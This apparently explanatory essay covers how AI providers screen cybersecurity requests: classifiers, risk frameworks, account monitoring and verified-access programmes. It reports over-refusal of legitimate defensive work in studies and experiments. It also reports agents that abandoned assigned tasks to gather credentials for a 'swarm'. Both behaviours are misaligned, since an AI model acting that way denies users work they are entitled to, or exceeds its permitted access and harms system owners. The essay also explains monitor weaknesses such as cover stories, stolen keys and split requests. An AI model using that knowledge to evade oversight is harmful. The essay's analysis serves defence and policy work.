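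None of these explanations requires the model to have a goal of its own. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues its own goals against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Harmful action that doesn't help with the assigned task, or that continues after the task is over, would be evidence of this. Anthropic found no such goals in its four incidents. The Hugging Face agents came closer to agentic misalignment, since some stopped working on their own challenges and collected access and credentials for what they called the "swarm".

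Even that behaviour began as a way to pass a test, and the wider access might have helped the agents pass it. Investigators could learn more by rerunning the agents with the challenge already marked as solved, or with no score at stake. If the agents stopped, the assigned goal would be enough to explain what they did. If they kept collecting credentials, the goal would not be enough, although habits learned in training could still explain the behaviour without intent. Neither result would settle who is legally responsible for the break-in.

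## Judging a single request

A model usually has to respond to a request before anyone knows what the user will do with the answer. The model may refuse because its developer trained it on examples based on a written policy. A classifier, a separate automated system, may also label the request or the answer as harmful and block it. Both safeguards must rely on the conversation and whatever material the agent has opened.

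### What the safeguards have to go on

Suppose a user asks an agent to look for weak passwords on a hospital's booking server. The files and systems the agent can see may add context to the request, such as a settings file with the hospital's name in it or a document listing the machines to test. The user may also claim to have the hospital's permission. The agent usually can't check that claim, because it has no way to contact the hospital and a forged contract can look the same as a real one.

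Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable is for the general public, and Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how Fable 5.1 screens requests in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older, less capable model answers blocked requests instead.

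The type of file in a request can hint at who is asking. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, which companies ship to customers, because attackers often have only the compiled version. This is a rough guide at best, since anyone can download open-source code and Anthropic acknowledges that some people examine compiled programs for innocent reasons.

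The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch in June. Most sessions presumably had nothing to do with security, so the rate was probably much higher for people who work in security. Later that month, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

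### Irregular's five properties

In February 2026, Linder and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, proposed that developers decide which requests to block by rating each one on five properties. Security experts wrote sample requests and looked for pairs that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. They refined the properties until they found no obvious counterexamples.

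| Property | What the experts rate | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none | Full or nearly full automation |
| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user is malicious | Negligible | Critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise shown in the model's response | No expertise | More than ten years' experience |
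| Defensive benefit | How much the response could improve security | Negligible | Essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | Extremely rare or never | Extremely common |

The first three properties help to estimate how useful a response would be to an attacker:

usefulness to an attacker ≈ increase in the chance that the attack succeeds × harm if it succeeds.

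Offensive risk covers the harm, and the increase in the chance of success depends on contribution and complexity. A model that does most of an expert's work could make an attack possible for a beginner, but one that repeats advice from a web search adds little. If a response could help with several attacks, an assessor can average the estimates or use the worst one.

The estimated benefit to defenders depends on how much a response helps and how often legitimate users need it. Linder and colleagues add up this benefit across all users but assess the danger one response at a time, since a small share of attacks causes most of the harm. Refusing a request that thousands of administrators make every day therefore loses a large total benefit, even if each answer helps only slightly.

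These ratings can distinguish between requests that attack catalogues put in the same category. For example, the experts rated the earlier request about a Windows login script as low risk and quite common. They rated a nearly identical request about a Cisco network device as medium risk, quite uncommon and much more technically demanding.

The framework doesn't determine which requests to refuse. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies, the strictest of which allows only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit. That policy rules out a request to review the settings of a company's domain names and suggest security improvements, because the experts rated its risk as medium, even though they thought it would contribute almost nothing to an attack and bring significant defensive benefit. The most permissive policy allows this request, but it also allows a request to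 silence security alerts about traffic to certain addresses, which might be routine maintenance or preparation for theft.

### From a code check to an attack

Linder and colleagues show how small additions to one request can increase the agent's contribution. The user first asks the agent to check a private collection of Python code.

| What the user asks for | Contribution to an attack | Reason |
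|---|---|---|
| Find syntax errors and unused components | None or almost none | The task has nothing to do with attacking |
| Find common security flaws | Minimal | An attacker would still have to work out how to use them |
| Find the flaws and write an exploit for each | Meaningful | The agent does the main technical work |
| Do all that, then find vulnerable systems online and attack them | Full or nearly full | The agent carries out most of the attack |

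The second request is ordinary defensive work. The experts rated a similar request, which also asked for repairs, as quite common among defenders. The third is harder to judge because a programmer might need a working exploit to convince a manager that a flaw is serious, but an attacker who had copied the code could use the same output.

In the first three requests, the agent works only on code that the user has supplied. In the fourth, it attacks strangers' computers, and nothing in the request suggests that the owners agreed. The content of a request can therefore provide some evidence about authorisation even when the model knows nothing about the user.

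### Why the framework leaves out stated intent

The experts who rated the requests ignored any purpose the user gave. Linder and colleagues' main reason is that malicious users can lie, as the GTG-1002 espionage group did. Changing the stated purpose also doesn't change the technical result, as in the earlier cloud-storage example.

Intent still matters indirectly, through a request's expected frequency. Linder and colleagues suggest that an unusual request may be weak evidence of malice, though they acknowledge that plenty of honest work, such as replacing a security certificate, is also rare. They also found expected frequency highly subjective, because experts' ratings depended on the companies where they had worked, and suggest using data on real requests instead.

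Ignoring stated purpose altogether seems too strict, because an admission of malicious intent is much better evidence than a denial. Both a tester and a thief have reason to say that they are testing a server, but few testers would say that they planned to rob its owner. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reflects this difference by prohibiting "any request with stated malicious intent", even from users whose identity and work Anthropic has checked.

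### Defenders who sound like attackers

Defenders have to discuss malware and break-ins to stop them, so their requests can resemble an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The requests were all part of an authorised exercise, so every refusal was a mistake.

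The three models dated from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and Campbell and colleagues identified both by searching the responses for typical phrases.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Without security keywords, such as "exploit" | 11.2% |
| With security keywords | 30.5% |
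| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |

The models refused requests with security keywords 2.72 times as often as requests without them. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent", but formed them by searching real requests for keywords. The keyword group may have contained more tasks that resembled attacks, so the keywords may not explain the whole difference.

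Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests AI models would refuse. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, programs that used only keywords and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, while those that used a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models apparently refused requests because their overall meaning was close to something harmful, not because they contained forbidden words.

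Refusals can interfere with urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none of those about reading logs. After a refusal, a student can try again or do the job by hand, but an agent working alone might stop halfway through a repair.

The strangest result is that users who said they were authorised were refused more often. Riskier tasks were not the only reason, because refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the same requests. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate such statements with cover stories. Requests with both a keyword and a statement of authorisation had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of them.

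Some suspicion of users who say they have permission could be reasonable. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an exploit and ten of them are criminals. Half of the 990 honest users and eight of the criminals say they have permission. Of these 503 people, 1.6% are criminals, compared with 1% of the whole group. The statement is therefore slight evidence against the user, but 495 of the 503 are telling the truth. A model that refused them all would turn away about 62 honest people for each criminal.

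Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The competition data can't show whether such a tradeoff is worthwhile, because none of the students were malicious users and the data therefore can't show how many attacks the same refusals would have prevented.

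### Checking the target

An agent can often find out more than a chatbot, because it can inspect the system that a user wants it to attack. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, published in June, argue that an agent should do so before it agrees to help. They propose three steps:

1. Examine the target, including its content and security certificates.
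2. Work out what kind of system it is.
3. Decide whether to help, using those findings together with the user's stated intent.

A tester might build a private copy of a famous website and give it the real site's address. An agent that considers only the address would refuse to test the copy, even though the test could hurt nobody. An agent may also make the more dangerous mistake of treating a live system as a practice one.

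Jones and colleagues sort targets into three groups. Agents should always refuse to attack "red" targets, which include government, healthcare, power and transport systems. They should always help with "green" ones, such as puzzles and dummy servers. Everything else is "yellow", and whether agents should help depends on context.

To see how agents behave now, the researchers gave eight models two sets of 20 web-hacking tasks and ran each task five times. The first set used dummy servers with the addresses of real websites, so an agent that looked closely could have found that the target was fake. In the second set, the agents saw the content of real websites in the red group, along with vulnerable pages that the researchers had inserted.

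| Model | Refused to attack a dummy server | Refused to attack a realistic red target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |

This is the reverse of what the researchers consider correct. The other three models also refused at most 5% of the realistic tasks. Across all eight models, the agent inspected the realistic target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. The wording of the tasks may explain part of the reversal, because unverified claims of permission can influence models, and the models that went ahead often cited authorisation as a reason.

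Better information about the target wouldn't have been enough. In a third test, the agents had to plan a security assessment of live websites without attacking them. When the researchers later asked the models what kind of site each one was, they correctly identified live sites between 44% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. Six of the eight models never refused. But helping with a plan is easier to defend than helping with a break-in, so these agents may not all have been wrong.

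The proposal also has a problem with authorised work. In the earlier hospital example, an agent following the red rule would refuse the testing firm. Inspecting the server would show that it belonged to a hospital, but not whether the hospital had asked for the test. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, most security work falls into the yellow group. There, the agent would still have to decide without knowing whether the owner had agreed.

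### Anthropic's prohibited and high-risk categories

Anthropic has put a version of this trade-off into practice. In July 2026, Anthropic described four categories that its classifiers use for Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, destroying data, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
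| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Writing secure code, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Prohibited uses offer far more to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual uses look just as alarming, but they are also part of a security professional's daily work. Anthropic separates the legitimate cases by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Fable's classifiers can't determine this, so they block both categories. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the same default for those two model families, although verified defenders can apply to have the block on high-risk dual use lifted.

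A request can be prohibited even if the person making it isn't malicious. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, including ways of avoiding detection. It blocks these techniques because they could do serious harm and often appear in real attacks. In Linder and colleagues' terms, this is a judgement about offensive risk and defensive benefit.

Requests with the same wording can also fall into different risk categories. Fable 5's classifiers treated a search for software flaws as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find those flaws, and as low-risk if they could. This makes sense as a way to limit what Fable adds to an attacker's abilities, but it may confuse users, who can't know how hard a flaw is to find before somebody has found it.

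### Content, stated purpose and context

Each kind of evidence leads to different errors.

| Basis for the decision | Harmful request it may allow | Legitimate request it may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A thief asks for a copy of a database, as an administrator would | A tester asks for an exploit to prove that a flaw is real |
| Stated purpose | A criminal gives a convincing cover story | An honest user's explanation sounds like an excuse |
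| Context | An intruder works from an employee's account, surrounded by ordinary files | A hired tester examines a real hospital's server |

Content is the hardest of the three to fake, because an attacker who wants an exploit eventually has to ask for something that will produce one. It is therefore a good basis for refusing requests that have little defensive value, such as writing ransomware. It works badly for less clear-cut requests, where a tester and a criminal need the same thing, because a developer who relies on content alone has to help both of them or neither.

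A user's stated purpose is easy to collect but also easy to invent. It is useful when it counts against the user, and it can help a model understand what an honest user needs. For example, if a student says an exercise is about stopping a particular piece of malware, the model can focus on detection and removal.

Context can distinguish requests with identical wording, but only if the agent can find the relevant facts. A document listing the systems in a security test might show that a supplier's machine is out of scope, but not that the person using the tester's account had stolen the password. An agent can also misread what it finds, as Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident.

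Combining the three would prevent some of these errors. A classifier could block the most harmful content whatever explanation the user gives, block any request where the user admits bad intent, and use the target and files to resolve some of the remaining cases. But even a system that judged every request sensibly could miss an attack split into innocent-looking requests.

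## Judging an account over time

A harmless-looking request can be part of an attack, and the requests before and after it may show this. Suppose a user asks an agent which machines on a network run an old version of database software. The answer could help an administrator plan updates or an intruder choose a target. Over the next week, the administrator's agent will probably update those machines. The intruder's agent might collect passwords from them, sort stolen files by how much they could sell for, and ask the same question about six other companies. By the end of the week, it would be fairly easy to tell the two users apart, which was impossible when each had made only the first request.

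Serious attacks also tend to leave long records. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need dozens or hundreds of turns with a model to get much help from it, and each turn is another chance to notice misuse. But one account may contain only part of an attack. OpenAI warns that a user can cause harm by combining steps that its rules permit individually, spread across several sessions, accounts and products.

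### From a fast check to a suspension

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI monitors activity in stages, and each stage handles fewer cases than the one before:

1. A fast classifier labels messages by topic. It only has to determine whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks.
2. A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, examines whatever the classifier flagged. It sorts the response into a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.
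3. If an account's activity reaches a set threshold, OpenAI may give the whole account a deeper automated review.
4. In some cases, a person reviews the account too.
5. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI tested the first two stages together and published their recall, the share of harmful cases detected. Recall was 80.6% for high-risk cybersecurity cases and 94.8% for biology. Within cybersecurity, it was 74.9% for users' prompts and 79.8% for the model's responses. The test set was deliberately difficult, with borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples, so recall may differ in ordinary use. OpenAI didn't publish a false-positive rate with these figures, so they don't show how many honest users the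 monitor flags.

If a user has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sends, even a request for a recipe. Activity in Codex can trigger these checks in ChatGPT, and new flags can extend them. OpenAI tells users that a safety notice doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule.

The company went further with GPT-6 Astra. On accounts the company considers higher-risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept, and the monitors consider more context, including other conversations. Two people could therefore get different answers to the same question because of what they asked in earlier conversations.

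OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide to the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, explains that the company sent suspicious traffic to an older, less capable model. OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases, but its later safeguards use both.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, describes the rules for suspending business customers. Suppose a company offers a coding assistant to 2,000 customers through OpenAI's programming interface, and one customer's activity exceeds the threshold. If the company labels each customer's requests with its own "safety identifier", OpenAI may suspend only that customer, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole company, and the other 1,999 customers lose the assistant too. The guide refers to a seven-day period of limited access, and a company that thinks OpenAI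 has made a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner.

Providers don't need to prove intent before they act. OpenAI prohibits malicious activity and may also restrict dual-use work if it sees signs of bad intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic blocked users without knowing whether they wanted to make a weapon. The users had evaded geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Evading the restrictions could justify a block whatever the research was for, so the block doesn't show that the research had a harmful purpose.

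### What 832 banned accounts had in common

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail for a thorough analysis, so the sample isn't representative of all banned accounts. They summarised what each user had done and matched the actions to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

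The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, by adding three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, technical skill, threat intelligence, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help cause the harm, and how easily the interface allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or possible consequences |

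Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a case still draws attention when one part is missing or unclear. They imagine an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. If this user scored 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplication would give 0 and addition would give 50. Addition also keeps the score above zero for someone who clearly intends harm and has built working malware but has no known victim yet.

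The inexperienced user's score of 50 would be above the banned accounts' average of 46.8. In principle, an account could score 65 with no points for threat. The total therefore measures how concerning the activity is, not the probability that the user is malicious.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to users asking for more help inside networks they had already entered. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. If Anthropic became better at finding serious attackers, the share would have risen even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

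Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools. The researchers removed skill from the total to avoid comparing it with itself, and found that it correlated with the remaining score at only r = 0.28, which accounts for roughly 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was a similarly poor guide, at r = 0.27. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) reports that the least skilled users had about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Even the GTG-1002 espionage group, which scored the maximum of 100, used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

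The content of users' requests was more informative. The strongest marker of a high-risk account was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, nearly ten points above the overall average. Many of the most common activities, however, were about as frequent among the riskiest accounts as among the least risky. For example, 84% of all accounts used Claude to help avoid detection.

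Part of that gap may exist because Guru and colleagues gave lateral movement one of the highest risk weights, which would tend to raise the scores of accounts that did it. They didn't check the scores against a separate measure, such as how much money or data each attacker took. Lateral movement is also too rare to serve as the main alarm, because a monitor triggered only by it would have missed 778 of the 832 accounts.

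The larger limitation is that Anthropic had already judged every account in the study to be malicious. Without honest accounts for comparison, the study can't give a false-positive rate. About 6.5% of the banned accounts showed lateral movement, or moving between machines, but hired testers do this too. If it appeared in only 0.01% of ordinary programmers' accounts but in half of all professional testers' accounts, it would be strong evidence against a programmer and no evidence against a tester.

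### Rare attackers and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Imagine a provider with one million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. These numbers are invented, as are the accuracy figures that follow. The monitor detects 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

- Correct flags: 95% of 100 = 95
- False flags: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
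- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.9%

Only 1 in 10,000 sessions is malicious, so more than 99 of every 100 flagged sessions are honest, even though the monitor classifies 99% of all sessions correctly. At ten minutes per flag, the provider would need about 1,700 hours of review to find 95 malicious sessions.

Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false flags, and 8.7% of all flags would be correct, assuming the monitor still detects 95% of malicious sessions. In practice, a classifier adjusted to raise fewer false flags usually misses more malicious sessions.

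A second sign can help much more if it is independent of the first. Suppose it appears in 80% of malicious sessions and 0.8% of honest ones, a ratio of 100 to 1. The provider now acts only on sessions with both signs.

| | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.1%, plus the second sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions flagged | 95 | 95 | 76 |
| Honest sessions flagged | 9,999 | About 1,000 | About 8 |
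| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 8.7% | About 90% |
| Malicious sessions missed | 5 | 5 | 24 |

The second sign multiplies the odds that a flagged session is malicious by 100, from 95:1,000 to 9,500:1,000, so about 90% of the sessions flagged by both signs are malicious. Requiring both signs also makes the provider miss 19 more attacks, so it might use the first sign to decide which sessions to watch and wait for the second before suspending anyone. With the less accurate monitor, the second sign would raise the share of flagged sessions that are malicious from 0.9% to only about 49%.

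Independence here means that honest sessions with the first sign are no more likely than other honest sessions to have the second. Security work easily breaks this assumption, because testers are hired to break into networks and that work can produce both signs. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false flags come from hired testers, and half of those sessions also show lateral movement, the second sign. The provider would then flag about 106 honest sessions alongside the 76 malicious ones, and only 42% of its flags would be correct.

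Counting flags over time has the same weakness. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of a tester's sessions, 1,000 sessions will produce about 50 flags. All 50 could have the same innocent explanation, so they may not be separate pieces of evidence. A threshold based on the number of flags is also harder on heavy users, unless the provider adjusts for usage. A complaint from the company under attack would be a better second sign, since a tester's client has no reason to make one.

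### Honest users who lose access

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will sometimes catch valuable defensive work. In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI warned that extra checks could also stop long-running agents or tasks not directly related to cybersecurity.

Several people on OpenAI's user forum describe losing access for ordinary work. Nobody has verified their claims, which give only one side. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reports pasting in the CVs of applicants for jobs as attack testers. Such CVs naturally list attack techniques. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user reports having an agent generate commands for moving their own servers, and suspects that the monitor misclassified administration as an attack.

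A user who doesn't know what caused a warning can't easily avoid another one. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* objects to a warning that identified neither the request nor the rule. Its writer builds business software, which routinely includes login systems, data exports and backups, so a vague warning leaves an honest programmer guessing which part of the work to avoid. Providers do have a reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would also help an attacker learn what the monitor detects.

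Security researchers have a related complaint about Claude. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one suspicious passage in a conversation can cause the safeguards to reject a simple follow-up, so researchers have to start again. Judging requests in context may help identify an attack split across several requests, but it can also make a routine question look like the next step in one.

A mistaken suspension can affect people who never sent a suspicious request. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) describes the suspension of more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Employees lost access to data and processes they needed for work, without a clear explanation or warning. A false cyber alarm could cause the same disruption, though this suspension may have had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

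Appeals correct some of these errors. Anthropic's published totals cover every kind of violation, so they say little about cybersecurity in particular.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Bans overturned per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so it reversed about one ban for every 270 it imposed. Some of the other 269 may also have been mistaken, because some honest users never appeal and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal. The recruiter on OpenAI's forum received a standard reply and doubted that a person had read the case. Appeals succeeded more often in 2026, which could be due to more mistaken bans, more careful reviews, or more appeals from people with good cases. None of these figures is a false-positive rate, which would require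 knowing how many honest accounts Anthropic banned and how many it left alone.

### Shared and stolen accounts

Account monitoring works best when each account has only one user. Suppose forty employees share an API key without separate identifiers. One lists the company's servers, another tests whether a flaw is exploitable, and a third exports customer records for an audit. In that order, the requests look like the stages of an intrusion, although each employee was doing ordinary work.

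When an outsider uses a stolen key, as GTG-50029 did, the owner's good record helps to hide the thief. A sudden change in behaviour can be a useful warning. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists logins from unexpected places, spikes in activity and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions.

Those signs are common in honest work too. An employee who travels might log in from a hotel, and a programmer with a deadline might run five agents at once. *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow* describes a user who was working from home through a remote connection when OpenAI suspended the account. The user thinks the system mistook this for account sharing. If a provider suspects theft, asking the owner to log in again is a less disruptive first step than a ban. It would interrupt a thief who had only a stolen session, and would take an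 honest traveller a minute.

### The cost in privacy

A provider has to keep some record of past requests to compare them with new ones. Nearly all of that record concerns people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, 999,900 of the million sessions are honest, and they may contain private code, customers' details or descriptions of weaknesses that a company hasn't fixed. These records would be valuable to an intruder, and the provider's own reviewers may read parts of them.

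Some of OpenAI's business customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, which limits what the company stores. For these customers, OpenAI can block individual requests in addition to applying its usual account-level rules. A customer who wants more privacy may therefore be interrupted more often. Retention limits can also make a mistake harder to explain. OpenAI has a separate monitor that can pause a task when an agent exceeds its instructions, but the company can't always give the customer a detailed reason because of its privacy commitments.

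Monitors can detect less when less data is linked. In some uses of OpenAI's API, requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor for agents can't assemble them into a complete sequence. It still examines each request, but without the context of what came before.

Appeals also raise privacy problems. OpenAI asks users to describe the blocked task briefly and leave out proprietary or sensitive information. A tester who has promised a client confidentiality may be unable to supply the best evidence of permission, the contract naming the client. Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. This can help stop an attacker who uses several services, but a mistaken suspicion might cause trouble for an honest user outside Claude.

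### Models on a user's own computer

Account monitoring can't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers. PiunikaWeb reports criticism of Claude's safeguards from Tim Becker, who argues that real attackers already rely on models they host themselves. On this view, monitoring mainly inconveniences honest researchers.

Becker's claim is too broad. The 832 accounts belonged to people Anthropic judged to be real attackers, and 80% of them had misused Claude Code. But Anthropic could study only people who used its own services, so those figures don't measure how many other attackers avoided commercial services. Those attackers may also have been more careful than the ones Anthropic caught.

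Bans could also make a provider's results look better than they are. If 50 banned attackers each downloaded a model and continued, the provider would record 50 fewer malicious accounts while the number of attacks stayed the same. The bans would still be useful if the downloaded model were weaker or took weeks to set up. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to know what attackers did after losing their accounts, but the provider's records end with the ban. The next victim's server logs might contain traces of the attack, but not the prompts.

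## Verifying users before granting wider access

A provider can avoid some false alarms about hired testers by finding out who they are before they start. Trusted access programmes relax safeguards for users whose identity and work the provider has checked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run one for cybersecurity. Many defenders need one because the public models are restricted. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

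### From application to withdrawal

Suppose the firm that tests the hospital's booking server wants Claude to write exploits. It would need Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Under the rules that Anthropic updated in October 2026, the process would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator applies from the account in which the firm will use Claude, and describes the firm's security work. Approval doesn't carry over to the firm's other accounts.
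2. The administrator shows a government photo ID, perhaps takes a live selfie, and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
3. The firm supplies evidence of its work. A testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw may be enough. A smaller firm with nothing of that kind needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.
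4. The firm attests to its account security. This includes login methods that resist phishing, API keys that it replaces at least weekly, company-controlled devices and background checks.
5. The firm applies separately to work for customers, because the basic approval covers only its own systems. The hospital could then receive finished reports that the firm's staff had reviewed, but it couldn't prompt the model.
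6. When work begins, Anthropic normally retains the firm's data, and people may review whatever the automated monitors flag.
7. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion.

OpenAI has a similar process, but approval alone doesn't relax the safeguards. According to OpenAI, an administrator also has to enable access for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, each user then turns on a switch that is off by default, so an approved analyst who is only fixing a spreadsheet can leave it off and keep the ordinary safeguards.

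OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out the general principle that vetting and monitoring should become stricter as a model becomes more powerful or permissive. If an account becomes riskier, OpenAI can take measures short of removal, such as lowering its usage quota, requiring a fresh login or moving it to a lower tier.

### The programmes in December 2026

Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which opened in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the program has more than 650 partners. Google prioritizes governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals and power companies, and large technology platforms.

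| Programme and tier | Who can join | Main work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | 25 users, with US government involvement in every review |
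| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, reviewing code, checking repairs | Ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, controlled research on flaws | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Google, Fairwind | Organisations | Authorised attack simulations, analysing malware | Internal security teams only |

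Anthropic includes its strongest model, Claude Mythos, in all three tiers and varies the work that each tier permits. OpenAI also varies the models. For example, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but users need Red for the same reduction on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher can therefore use Anthropic's best model for defensive work with relaxed safeguards, but not OpenAI's best general model.

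Anthropic reserves the Specialized tier for teams that attack systemically important infrastructure to test it. Applicants have to show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use the Defense tier.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners must track which employees use the models, and can't share or resell their access.

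### OpenAI's example from May 2026

Daybreak's access programme was originally called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates it with two requests about a flaw in widely used web software. The flaw had been public since December 2025. The first request was for a working demonstration of it, with documentation, and the follow-up was to try the demonstration on a live system.

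| Request | GPT-5.5, ordinary access | GPT-5.5, trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the flaw | Blocked, or the model offers safer help, such as a check for affected versions | Writes a vulnerable test server, an exploit and notes on reducing the risk | Not shown |
| Try it on a live system | Not shown | Declines, and offers to help check systems the user owns | Prepares the attack and reports breaking into a test service |

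The first request had the same wording at both access levels, and the user gave no reason for it and claimed no permission. The outcome differed because OpenAI had approved the account for wider access. Verification can therefore settle cases where a tester and a criminal send identical requests, provided OpenAI approved the right person.

The live system is more troubling because the request gave only an address, which doesn't establish who owns the machine, and the published answer doesn't mention an ownership check. Approved users have agreed to test only systems they own or have permission to test, so GPT-5.5-Cyber in effect relied on that promise. An agent that examined its target first, as Jones and colleagues recommend, might at least detect that it had the wrong machine.

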